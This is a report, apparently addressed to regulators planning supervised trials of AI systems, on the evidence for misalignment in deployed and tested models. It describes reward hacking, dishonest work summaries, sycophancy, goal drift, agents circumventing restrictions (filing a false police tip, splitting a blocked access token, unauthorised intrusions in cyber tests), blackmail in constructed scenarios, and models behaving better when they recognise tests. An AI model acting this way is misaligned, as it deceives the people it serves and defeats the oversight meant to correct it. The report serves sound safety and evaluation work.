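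Rates in real use look far lower than those in the table. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, from the same set of summaries, reports that Anthropic's automated monitoring found Mythos Preview circumventing restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its completions (the separate outputs it produces) and being clearly dishonest in fewer than 0.0002%. The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, since most real tasks can be done honestly and one task may need many completions. If an agent needed 200 completions to finish a job, a rate of 0.01% per completion could still affect about one job in 50. Monitoring also misses any misbehaviour that the monitor doesn't recognise.

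Several of the shortcuts look like ordinary errors to an outside observer. *Reward Hacking* lists models fabricating input data, citing sources they hadn't consulted and reinterpreting a problem without saying so. A deployer who found an invented citation would naturally call it a hallucination.

Deployers often read only an agent's summary of its work, so the honesty of those summaries also matters. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) reports that, on one of Anthropic's tests, the share of dishonest summaries of coding work fell from 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 4.6% for Claude Fable 5. A bank that tested its coding agent with the older model would therefore have learned little about how far to trust the newer one.

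### The sycophantic update to ChatGPT

The best-documented case in a mass-market product is an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind OpenAI's ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

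The cause was partly a training signal that the update added, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early view was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial separately, but together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. People often like answers that agree with them, so a model can earn a thumbs-up by agreeing. This fits the definition of reward hacking fairly well, although OpenAI didn't call it that. The ratings were meant to track helpfulness, but the model could raise them without being more helpful.

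OpenAI checked the update in several ways before launch. The results of its offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared sets of questions, generally looked good. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version while the company tracked their ratings, preferences and usage. The users seemed to like it. None of the checks measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had been discussing the risk for a while.

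The only warning came from expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model. Some were concerned about its tone and style, and some felt its behaviour was slightly off, but none explicitly mentioned sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these impressions against good figures and chose to launch.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. OpenAI monitored early usage and feedback over the weekend and could see by Sunday that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The update had been fully released for about two days before the first fix and about four before the old version was back.

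The A/B test resembled a sandbox trial because a firm watched the results from a limited number of real users. It failed because it measured success in almost the same way as the new training signal did. A bigger test with the same measures would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

The full release exposed the problem quickly, but its scale would be hard to match in a sandbox. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and they could post strange answers online for others to compare. A financial adviser testing a chatbot with 500 customers would have far fewer people to notice and compare such answers.

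OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and promised to block launches over problems such as deception, even when A/B test results look good. More simply, a regulator could ask for testers' informal impressions along with the agreed metrics, because an exit report that covered only the metrics would have described this update as a success.

### Goal drift in simulated trading

Unlike sycophancy, which can appear in a single reply, goal drift only shows over a series of actions. To measure it, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put models in charge of a simulated investment fund. Each model had a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, and traded shares over a series of simulated quarters. It then received news articles and emails from stakeholders that pushed it towards the opposite goal, such as profit, but contained no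 instruction to change.

The drift score compared each run with one that had no such pressure. If a model put 80% of its budget into low-emission companies without pressure and 60% under pressure, its score was 0.2. All four models drifted. After 30 steps, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the instructions simply stated that the goal was profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was to cut emissions. A reminder that this was the model's "one and only goal" greatly reduced the drift.

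In a harder version, the model first had to pursue profit temporarily and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a temporary phase of 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet barely drifted after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. The models were worse at selling shares they no longer needed than at buying the right new ones. A supervisor who reviewed only the agent's trades could therefore miss the drift, because it showed up in shares the agent failed to sell.

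Arike and colleagues then tested what caused the drift. When they replaced the temporary phase with a meaningless message of the same length, most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the original instruction wasn't the main cause. When they replaced the model's own past responses with random text, drift tended to increase with the number of those responses. This suggests that the models were copying the pattern of their earlier behaviour, although most of the correlations weren't statistically significant.

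Newer models resist this kind of pressure much better. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the trading test and found almost no drift over 30 steps in any model except the older GPT-4o mini. They then let the newer models take over a fund that GPT-4o mini had already moved away from its original goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had barely drifted on their own, continued the drift. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently followed the original goal.

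A deployer could cause the same problem by changing models in the middle of a long task. Suppose the billing agent that had stopped trying to settle a dispute fairly gets a new underlying model. The new model might behave perfectly in fresh tests but still press the customer for money, because its context contains forty emails' worth of bad examples. Airlock participants' concern about unannounced model changes therefore applies even if the new model is better.

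Some apparent drift comes from unclear instructions. GPT-5-mini followed its goal consistently after the handover only when the instructions explicitly required it to use its whole budget, including the shares it already held. A regulator who suspects drift should check the instructions first, since rewriting them is much easier than retraining a model.

Menon and colleagues also built a simulated emergency room. They instructed the model to put insured patients first, while messages from administrators and the deaths of patients pushed it to treat the sickest. The effect of an inherited history depended heavily on the setting, so the trading results may not carry over to other products. In the emergency room, most people would prefer the model that drifted. A drift score measures only how far an agent departs from its instructions, so a regulator would have to judge separately whether the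 instructions were acceptable.

Arike and colleagues acknowledge that these simulations are artificial. Few real agents face such a stark choice between goals or such persistent pressure to abandon one. Evidence from an agent with real customers is messier but more realistic.

### Project Vend as a supervised trial

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small self-service shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The first phase lasted a month, according to Al-Sibai of Futurism. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and used Slack to deal with customers, who were Anthropic employees. People restocked the fridge and watched how the agent behaved. This was very close to a supervised deployment sandbox, except that the developer was both participant and supervisor.

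Claudius was supposed to make a profit, but it lost money. Some of its failures were ordinary errors. Anthropic reports that Claudius told customers to pay into an account it had invented, and that it passed up $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online.

Claudius's discounts are harder to classify. Staff talked it into providing many discount codes, and it gave some items away for free. When an employee questioned a 25% staff discount in a shop where almost every customer was staff, Claudius announced a plan to eliminate discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. If the trial had ended just after the announcement, its supervisors might have reported the problem as solved.

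Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which Claudius had newer models, better tools and a manager, which was an AI agent called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But Seymour tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. It approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them.

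This may be the project's best evidence of misalignment, because the models' generosity seems to have moved from discounts to refunds instead of stopping. Anthropic suspects that training the models to be helpful led them to make business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. A deployer who tracked only discounts would have reported an 80% improvement. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Anthropic kept changing the setup and opened more shops, so some of the extra refunds may reflect extra sales.

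The second phase also produced a natural example of goal drift. The two agents were supposed to discuss business strategy, but staff sometimes found in the morning that the agents had spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". More forceful instructions eventually stopped this. No customer took part in those conversations, so a trial that recorded only customer chats would have missed them.

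The strangest episode began on 31 March 2025, when Claudius described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist. It later claimed to have visited the Simpsons' fictional address to sign a contract, and the next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It then recorded a meeting with Anthropic's security team that never happened, and returned to normal. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered this. The false statements served no obvious purpose, so they don't count as deception, but they could easily have misled a customer. A supervisor who checked the logs one day a week would probably have missed such a short episode.

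Project Vend also turned up conventional problems. Both agents were ready to agree to a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Claudius also offered an employee a security job at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

Many of these discoveries depended on customers who enjoyed trying to trick the agent. After several months Anthropic's staff did this less, so the company invited reporters from the *Wall Street Journal* to try. A sandbox with ordinary customers would probably produce fewer discounts obtained by manipulation, but the agents held their overnight conversations without being provoked.

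### Unintended actions on real websites

More recent evidence concerns agents that act on the open internet. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes Claude models doing four kinds of things they shouldn't have done:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
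- working around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token;
- using link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal impact. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic describes most of them as "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task as given, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. One might expect this from training that rewards finished tasks. In a customer-service product, the same habit could lead an agent to approve its own refund request because no manager had replied.

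The case that attracted the most attention took place on 18 July, when Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page concerned an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and included a police tip form. The model filled it in, claiming to remember "someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page described no suspect. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions banned logging in, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but didn't rule out submitting forms.

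The tip was false and could have misled an investigator. But one episode doesn't establish that the model systematically causes false beliefs, which the definition of deception requires. The model may have invented the memory just because the form required text. To find out, Anthropic could give it many similar forms, including some it could complete truthfully, and see whether it invents information only when the truth wouldn't be enough to finish the task.

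The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it. They found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The spam filter had prevented any harm, so nobody outside Anthropic had a reason to investigate. If this had happened in an EU sandbox, it probably wouldn't have met the definition of a serious incident.

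Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations. It plans to keep the restriction until it has confirmed that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This protects other people's websites, but it also makes the next misbehaviour of this kind more likely to appear first at a deployer, so deployers' records matter more.

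Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than a group of incidents in cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four of these incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed an incident from January 2026 that it found only in August. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar or worse severity.

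In separate tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). This time the testers had deliberately enabled internet access.

These tests were very different from ordinary use because the testers had asked the models to break into systems and had switched off the usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic believes such behaviour is unlikely when nobody has told the model to conduct a cyberattack. It also notes that in the four incidents the models kept to the exercise and never tried to hide their actions. However, when researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the target was real, Mythos 5 still attacked. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate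 of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents.

Qi, Wright and colleagues consider reward hacking a plausible cause of the real incidents. They trained a model, Hacker-Opus, to reward hack, and note that the version they started from never carried out unauthorised cyberattacks. They also expect reward hacking to become harder to remove as models get smarter. If reward hacking is the cause, a deployer could spend months investigating a product's instructions when the problem came from coding tasks the developer had set long before.

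### Behaviour that researchers have had to provoke

Deception that serves a longer plan has appeared mainly in simulations. In Vending-Bench 2, a simulated version of the vending business, Claude Opus 4.6 earned $8,017, compared with a previous best of $5,478. It did so partly through price collusion, deception and false claims, according to *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* (2026). Claudius, an earlier model that ran a real shop, gave too much away, so a regulator who had watched only Claudius would not have prepared for a model that cheats to make money.

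In other constructed scenarios, Anthropic has seen agents alter records, hide changes to code, mislabel transcripts and coach a person to act on their behalf. In a test set in a fictional company, earlier Claude models sometimes resorted to blackmail. According to heise's *Anthropic finds answer*, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has avoided blackmail in that test. This is progress unless the newer models have only learned to recognise the scenario.

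None of this proves that such behaviour is absent from ordinary use. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos Preview found no long-term strategic deception, but a model that was good at it would also be difficult to catch. For now, a regulator should treat these behaviours as possible but unobserved, and expect a live trial to reveal other kinds of misalignment first:

| Behaviour | When it can appear | Where it has appeared | How it came to light |
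|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | In the first replies | Full release of ChatGPT | Usage and user feedback, within two days |
| Reward hacking | On the first task that is hard to do honestly | Coding and computer-use tests | Tasks with no honest solution |
| Working around restrictions | On the first blocked task | Real websites, during tests and internal use | The developer's own checks, which took over two months in one case |
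| Goal drift | After dozens of steps, or overnight | Simulated trading and Project Vend | Comparing conduct with the original goal |
| Blackmail, sabotage and planned deception | Unknown in ordinary use | Constructed scenarios | Researchers designing the temptation |

The second column shows how long the agent has been working on a task, which can differ greatly from the length of the trial. A chatbot that starts afresh with every customer could spend six months in a sandbox without ever running long enough to drift. An agent that works on one insurance claim for a week, with its whole history in view, would be more likely to drift, even in its first month in the sandbox.

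## Would a model behave the same if it could tell it was being tested?

Models do not always behave the same when they can tell they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the forum writer peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2, one of Anthropic's newest models, in an environment built to tempt it into cheating. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. This was a couple of days' work on one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

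Evaluation awareness matters less for most conventional harms than for deception. A chatbot with the wrong fees on file will still give the wrong fees if it notices a test, but a deceptive chatbot already has the right answer and can switch to giving it. Suppose a chatbot misleads 10% of customers who ask for refunds, but recognises nine in ten test conversations and answers those honestly. A test would put the rate at about 1%, and a small test would probably find no misleading answers. The regulator would learn little from that clean result about how the chatbot treats customers afterwards.

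A model could behave differently under test without plotting against its testers. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) draws a parallel with Volkswagen cars, whose software recognised emissions tests and cut pollution during them. The software did this without reasoning about regulators. Training could similarly lead a model to behave better when it detects signs of a test.

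### How well models recognise tests

*Large language models often know when they are being evaluated* (2025), by Needham, Edkins and colleagues, was the first systematic benchmark of whether models can tell tests from real use. They collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked nine leading models which ones came from tests. They scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, on which guessing scores 0.5 and the maximum is 1. The best result was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work.

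*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) updated the method with newer tests and more varied real conversations. The 12 models it tested scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors. The real conversations came from public collections, so the scores might differ on a bank's own traffic.

Both studies asked the models directly. Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, provided it answers honestly. A model's written reasoning gives a lower limit, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down.

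The two limits can be far apart. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured both for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. When asked, the model recognized at least 98.9% of runs in every set of conventional tests as tests, often from obvious features such as exam-style questions. Without being asked, it mentioned being in an alignment test in 26.8% of runs designed to provoke scheming and 1.2% of runs designed to provoke reward hacking. For reward hacking, the share of runs in which awareness could have affected the result is therefore between 1% and 100%.

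### Covert actions before and after training

The best evidence that awareness changes behaviour comes from *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a September 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues measured how often models took covert actions, meaning they deliberately withheld or distorted information that mattered to their task. They then trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about written principles against such conduct before acting. Across 26 kinds of test, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

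The thirtyfold improvement came with an increase in the models' awareness of being tested. Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn says in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that some of the alignment training at least doubled this awareness. The researchers checked whether this affected the models' behaviour by editing their written reasoning. Covert actions became more common when they removed passages about being tested, and less common when they added them. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from models recognising the tests, and it's unclear how much would persist in ordinary use.

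Models can also become aware of tests through training that doesn't target deception. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied an earlier stage of o3's training, which aimed only to make the model more capable. The share of alignment tests in which the model mentioned being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% during that stage, even though the training included no such tests. They suggest this is probably because thinking about how a task will be scored helps a model score well. They call this broader habit "metagaming".

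In one of their tests, which pushes the model to falsify a log, misbehaviour fell from 95.2% at the end of that stage to 0.7% in the released o3. Reasoning about oversight or scoring also fell, from 54.9% to 2.7%. The model may have become honest for good reasons, or it may have stopped writing down its reasoning about oversight and scoring. Schoen and Nitishinskaya are still working on how to distinguish the two.

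Awareness doesn't always improve behaviour, either. In another test, the model learned that a high score would block its deployment. Metagaming more than doubled between the same two versions, and misbehaviour rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. So a regulator can't assume that the true rate of misbehaviour is higher than the measured one.

### The latest figures

Developers have been reporting for over a year that models can recognise tests. In October 2025, Anthropic withheld the full results of its blackmail and similar tests for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model recognised them so often that the company didn't trust the results, according to an extract quoted by Willison (2025). Ivanov notes in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* that Apollo cited Claude Opus 4.6's awareness of being tested as a reason it couldn't properly assess the model's alignment.

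The figures since then don't show a simple trend. Forkast reports that Apollo found OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol voiced awareness in 16% of samples, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Anthropic uses interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity, to judge whether awareness shaped a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the share of audit transcripts where it did rose from 32% for Opus 5 to 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Claude Mythos 5.2. The two 43% figures measure different things, so they can't be used to compare how aware the two companies' models are.

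Regulators most need to know how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, but the evidence on this is weaker. Anthropic reported only "modest behavioral effects" for Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026, although the model's internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use. For Mythos 5.2, cheema complains that the system card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the change.

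OpenAI reports that, in a test of whether a model facing a very hard task will exceed its authorised scope, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. This may be a large improvement in safety, but OpenAI also found Astra less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, which would make it harder to tell from that reasoning whether awareness of being tested played a part. A week after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability, and that readers should consider the results alongside its findings on awareness.

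After Claude Mythos 5 acted against real people during a cybersecurity test, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Anthropic both found it the most aggressive of the models they compared. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognized they were being tested. A sandbox supervisor with a few hundred transcripts is unlikely to be able to settle that question.

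### What might give a sandbox away

A model has no access to the sandbox agreement. It can recognise a trial only from what reaches it in its instructions, the conversation and the responses of its tools. Many of the likely cues are therefore within the firm's control:

| Possible cue | Where it could arise | Does a live trial need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic customers or records | Test environments such as the FCA's Supercharged Sandbox | No |
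| Test accounts with placeholder names or round balances | Checks by the firm's own staff | No |
| Instructions that mention a trial or a regulator | Any trial | No, since the firm can keep this in its paperwork |
| Customers who mention the trial | Trials that recruit volunteers | Hard to prevent |
| Actions that have no effect, such as payments that never arrive | Shadow runs of agents | No, if the agent's actions are real |
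| Approval steps and visible monitoring | Closely supervised trials | Sometimes, for safety |

Shadow runs are the safest way to trial an agent, but they are also among the easiest for it to recognise. An agent that books an appointment and then checks the calendar might notice that the booking isn't there. A note-taker has few clues that it is in a shadow run, because its job ends when it has written the note.

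A firm could test how recognisable its trial is to the model by adapting the benchmark Li and colleagues released. It would mix transcripts from the trial with others from ordinary use and ask the model, in a fresh conversation, to sort them. This needs only normal paid access to the model. A score close to 0.5 would be reassuring, while a score of 0.9 would be a good reason to distrust a report that found no deception. None of the published sandbox results described so far includes this check.

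### Do live trials have an advantage?

Live trials seem to avoid much of the problem because their inputs are real. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify 300,000 real ChatGPT conversations, it labelled only 5.38% as tests. Many of these came from people informally trying out the model or wanting help with schoolwork. Metagaming appeared in 0.12% of the real conversations, compared with 76% of the reward-hacking tests.

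Live use also reveals failures that tests have missed. OpenAI paused internal use of a new long-running model after it misbehaved, and built new tests from the incidents. Improving the model's results on these tests made it behave more safely in actual use. A sandbox would ideally work much like this, although OpenAI had trained the model and could change it.

Only trials with real inputs have this advantage, which excludes workshops and synthetic data. It is also distinct from the other benefits of realism. For example, TORTUS's filter performed worse on real notes than on virtual ones, but messy audio and varied templates can explain that without any awareness of being tested.

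A model may also fail to recognise a real situation as real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the AISI test in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation, as it had in the original incident, and gave invalid justifications for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models. They advise evaluators to count such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. Sandbox supervisors should probably adopt the same rule, or "the model thought it was being tested" will become an excuse in exit reports.

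A bigger weakness of live trials is that ordinary customers seldom create situations in which a model would gain from deception. How much this matters depends on the deception. The shop chatbot that gives false refund dates needs only customers who want refunds, and a live trial would have plenty of them. But researchers provoked blackmail by letting a model discover that it was about to be replaced and that the person responsible had a secret. A bank could run its complaints chatbot for years without a similar situation arising. Laboratory tests can create such situations, but a model can tell that it is being tested much more easily there than in a live trial.

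A live trial may also involve closer supervision than later use. Schoen and Nitishinskaya point out that a model that behaves well mainly because it believes someone is monitoring it will do so only where it holds that belief. In Utah's trials, physicians first approve every prescription renewal and later check only a sample. A system whose instructions mentioned the physicians' approval could behave well in the first phase for a reason that no longer applied in the third. There is no sign that either firm's system does this. The state could guard against it by keeping the instructions identical across phases, or by checking a large sample again after the instructions change.

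### Is awareness less dangerous than it seems?

The essay *Deployment Awareness* argues that testing can still catch a deceptive model that recognises most tests, because the model will miss some. If it recognised 99% of tests, it would mistake about ten in a thousand for real use. If it deceived people in half of those, the testers would have about five examples to investigate.

This is a good reply to the claim that testing is useless if a model can tell it is being tested. It works only if someone reads the individual failures, since five in a thousand would barely affect an average. It also requires the unrecognised tests to contain a real temptation to misbehave. The most tempting scenarios may be the most contrived, and so the easiest to recognise.

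The five examples may also be hard to spot. When peralice ran a wider set of tests on Fable 5.2, the model misreported numbers in its own code. Its account of its work seemed fine, so peralice at first thought the automated graders had wrongly marked honest runs as cheating.

### Tests built from past conversations

OpenAI has tried to make tests as realistic as live use. In *Sidestepping evaluation awareness and anticipating misalignment with production evaluations* (December 2025), Williams, Raymond and Carroll proposed taking a real conversation with an existing model, removing identifying details, cutting it off after one of the user's messages and having a new model write the next reply. Automated graders then check these replies, which no user receives, for misbehaviour.

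Williams and colleagues later tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models. GPT-5.2 classified 5.12% of the simulated conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real ones. When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after a release, the method correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12 of 13 comparisons, compared with 7 of 13 for tests made from prompts that had caused trouble before.

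The simulation was much less reliable at predicting exact rates. Its forecasts for GPT-5.4 were on average no better than assuming that rates would stay the same as for the previous model. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute this mostly to differences between the simulated and real environments, which better engineering might fix. They also found, in a retrospective check, that an automated audit of simulated conversations would have caught calculator hacking before OpenAI released GPT-5.1, the first model to do it. They call this limited evidence because it concerns a single, fairly common behaviour.

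Agents are harder to simulate because their tools respond to what they do. OpenAI used a second model to imitate those responses, drawing on the original conversation, a copy of the code and records of past tool use. A third model was asked to pick the real run from each pair, and it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, about as often as it would have by guessing.

This method could suit a sandbox well. When a supplier updates the model behind a bank's chatbot, the bank could replay last month's complaints through the new version before any customer uses it. Outsiders can do something similar with public conversations. Forecasts of OpenAI's real rates were typically off by a factor of 2.44 when based on a public collection, compared with 1.75 when based on OpenAI's recent data. A regulator could use public conversations to find large problems.

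Realistic tests might be harder to run when a company changes supplier. Li and colleagues found that conversations written by Claude models looked more like real use than those written by GPT or Gemini models, whichever model was judging. The difference remained after they replaced the last nine messages. A bank that replayed its old GPT conversations through Claude might therefore get a less realistic test than OpenAI did when it moved from one GPT-5 model to the next.

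Replayed conversations also contain only the temptations that were in the originals. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. They suggest choosing conversations in which misbehaviour is more likely, then correcting for this when estimating the overall rate. Testers in a sandbox could also change one detail of a real complaint, such as the amount the bank would have to pay, and check that the edited version still looks real.

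### Measuring and suppressing awareness inside the model

Another approach uses interpretability to make the model treat a test as real. Researchers find a pattern of internal activity associated with being tested, suppress it and run the test again. When Anthropic did this with Opus 4.6, misaligned behaviour rose moderately, according to the system card extract that Ivanov quotes. The model's earlier good behaviour had therefore depended partly on its awareness of being tested, but most of it seems to have had other causes.

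Testers cannot confirm that the method has removed all of a model's awareness of being tested, and suppressing a pattern may disturb other things the model does. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six models whose internal workings are open to researchers and concluded that no single metric captures awareness. It distinguishes between what a model represents internally, what it writes about being tested and what changes its behaviour. A test that suppresses one of these could leave another in place.

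Access is the more immediate obstacle for a sandbox. A bank that rents a model over the internet can't see or alter the model's internal activity, and neither can the bank's regulator, but the developer can. The bank could send the developer a sample of its trial conversations, with customers' details removed, and ask whether the model's internal activity more closely resembles what the developer sees in tests or in ordinary use. The developer could also rerun the conversations while suppressing the model's awareness of being tested, and report how many answers became less honest.

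## What would have to be recorded, and who could record it?

If a regulator had complete logs of what an AI system received, what it did and what changed as a result, the regulator could distinguish most misalignment from ordinary faults. A deployer can usually keep those logs. It is harder to find out why the system behaved as it did, because the developer holds most of the evidence.

The useful records form six layers, listed here roughly from the easiest to obtain to the hardest:

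- outcome measures and complaints, such as the share of cases an agent closes and the number of customers who write back;
- full transcripts, including the deployer's instructions to the model;
- logs of an agent's tool calls (its requests to other software, for example to look up an order or send a payment), together with the responses and the real effects;
- the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, which many models produce before they answer;
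- internal activations, the numbers inside a model as it processes text;
- the training history, including the tasks the developer set and how it scored them.

### A refund that never arrived

Suppose a shop's customer-service agent tells a customer that it has refunded $245 and closes the case, but no money arrives. The shop's outcome measures improve because they count another case closed without a human. A week later the customer complains. The cause could be a slow bank, a broken payment system, the wrong account number or a false statement by the agent. The shop would find such cases sooner if it matched closed refund cases against outgoing payments every night.

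The transcript shows that the agent claimed to have made the payment, rather than promising to look into it. An investigator can also check whether the shop's instructions told the agent to reassure people regardless of what had happened. But the message to the customer would be the same whether or not the agent had sent the money.

The tool log narrows the explanation most:

| What the log shows | What probably happened |
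|---|---|
| The agent requested the refund and received a confirmation, but no money left the account | The payment system failed |
| The agent requested a refund for the wrong order and received a confirmation | The agent made an error |
| The agent requested the refund and received an error message | The agent reported success despite evidence of failure |
| The agent never requested the refund | The agent reported something it hadn't done |

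The last two rows still don't establish reward hacking or deception, because the agent may have misread an error message or lost track of its work, so the shop needs to compare many cases. A merely confused agent should sometimes tell customers that a successful refund failed. If nearly all the agent's mistakes help it close cases, the shop could try letting it close a case by passing a failed refund to a human. A sharp fall in false reports would suggest that the agent had been claiming success to finish its task, which is reward hacking.

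Reward hacking and deception can overlap. An agent that wrongly marks a case as resolved, but tells the customer nothing, is only reward hacking. But if an agent repeatedly records failed payments correctly in its notes for staff while telling customers that the money is on its way, and they stop asking for it as a result, the agent meets the definition of deception.

Written reasoning could help to explain a single incident. If the model wrote that the payment had failed but that a confirmation would close the case, that would be strong evidence against an honest mistake, while a misreading of the error message would point towards one. If the reasoning didn't mention the payment, the developer could examine the model's activations for signs that it had registered the failure. The training history might explain the habit. If the developer had scored agents on their closing messages without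 checking the payments, it would have rewarded false confirmations, and other companies' products built on the same model would probably have the same problem.

### The lowest layer that separates each behaviour

For most kinds of misalignment, the tool log is the first layer that lets an investigator tell the behaviour apart from a conventional harm:

| Behaviour | What it resembles | Lowest layer that separates them | What to compare |
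|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Inaccurate advice | Transcripts | Answers to the same question from users with opposite opinions |
| Reward hacking | Poor performance | Tool logs and real effects | Failures that raise the score and failures that lower it |
| Deception | An honest mistake | Tool logs, including retrieved documents | What the system had received and what it told people, over many cases |
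| Working around restrictions | A security breach by an outsider | Tool logs | The agent's actions before and after something blocked it |
| Goal drift | Data drift | Tool logs for the whole task | Later actions and the original instruction |
| Deliberate underperformance | Inaccuracy | Written reasoning | The stated plan and the result |

Testers could detect deliberate underperformance from outcomes alone if they gave a model the same task with and without a reason to fail. But they would have to guess what reason would lead it to underperform, and ordinary customers are unlikely to supply that reason.

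Records would have to cover whole tasks, because each step can look harmless on its own. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner detected an access token and blocked the attempt, so the model split the token into two pieces and reassembled them while its program was running. A log of only blocked actions would have included the first attempt but missed the successful workaround.

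Outcome measures are still worth collecting because they can point to problems that nobody thought to look for. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using reasoning models to study how users respond, in order to detect that a model has done something wrong and diagnose it. For example, a customer who writes "you already told me that was done" gives the shop a useful clue.

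Dashboards are less informative by themselves. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* discusses one that tracks a medical AI's outputs, the quality of its inputs and how often clinicians agree with it. Participants liked its simplicity but warned that gradual, significant changes could fail to show up in these measures. They also stressed that the dashboard can't show whether an error has occurred, so someone has to investigate each alert.

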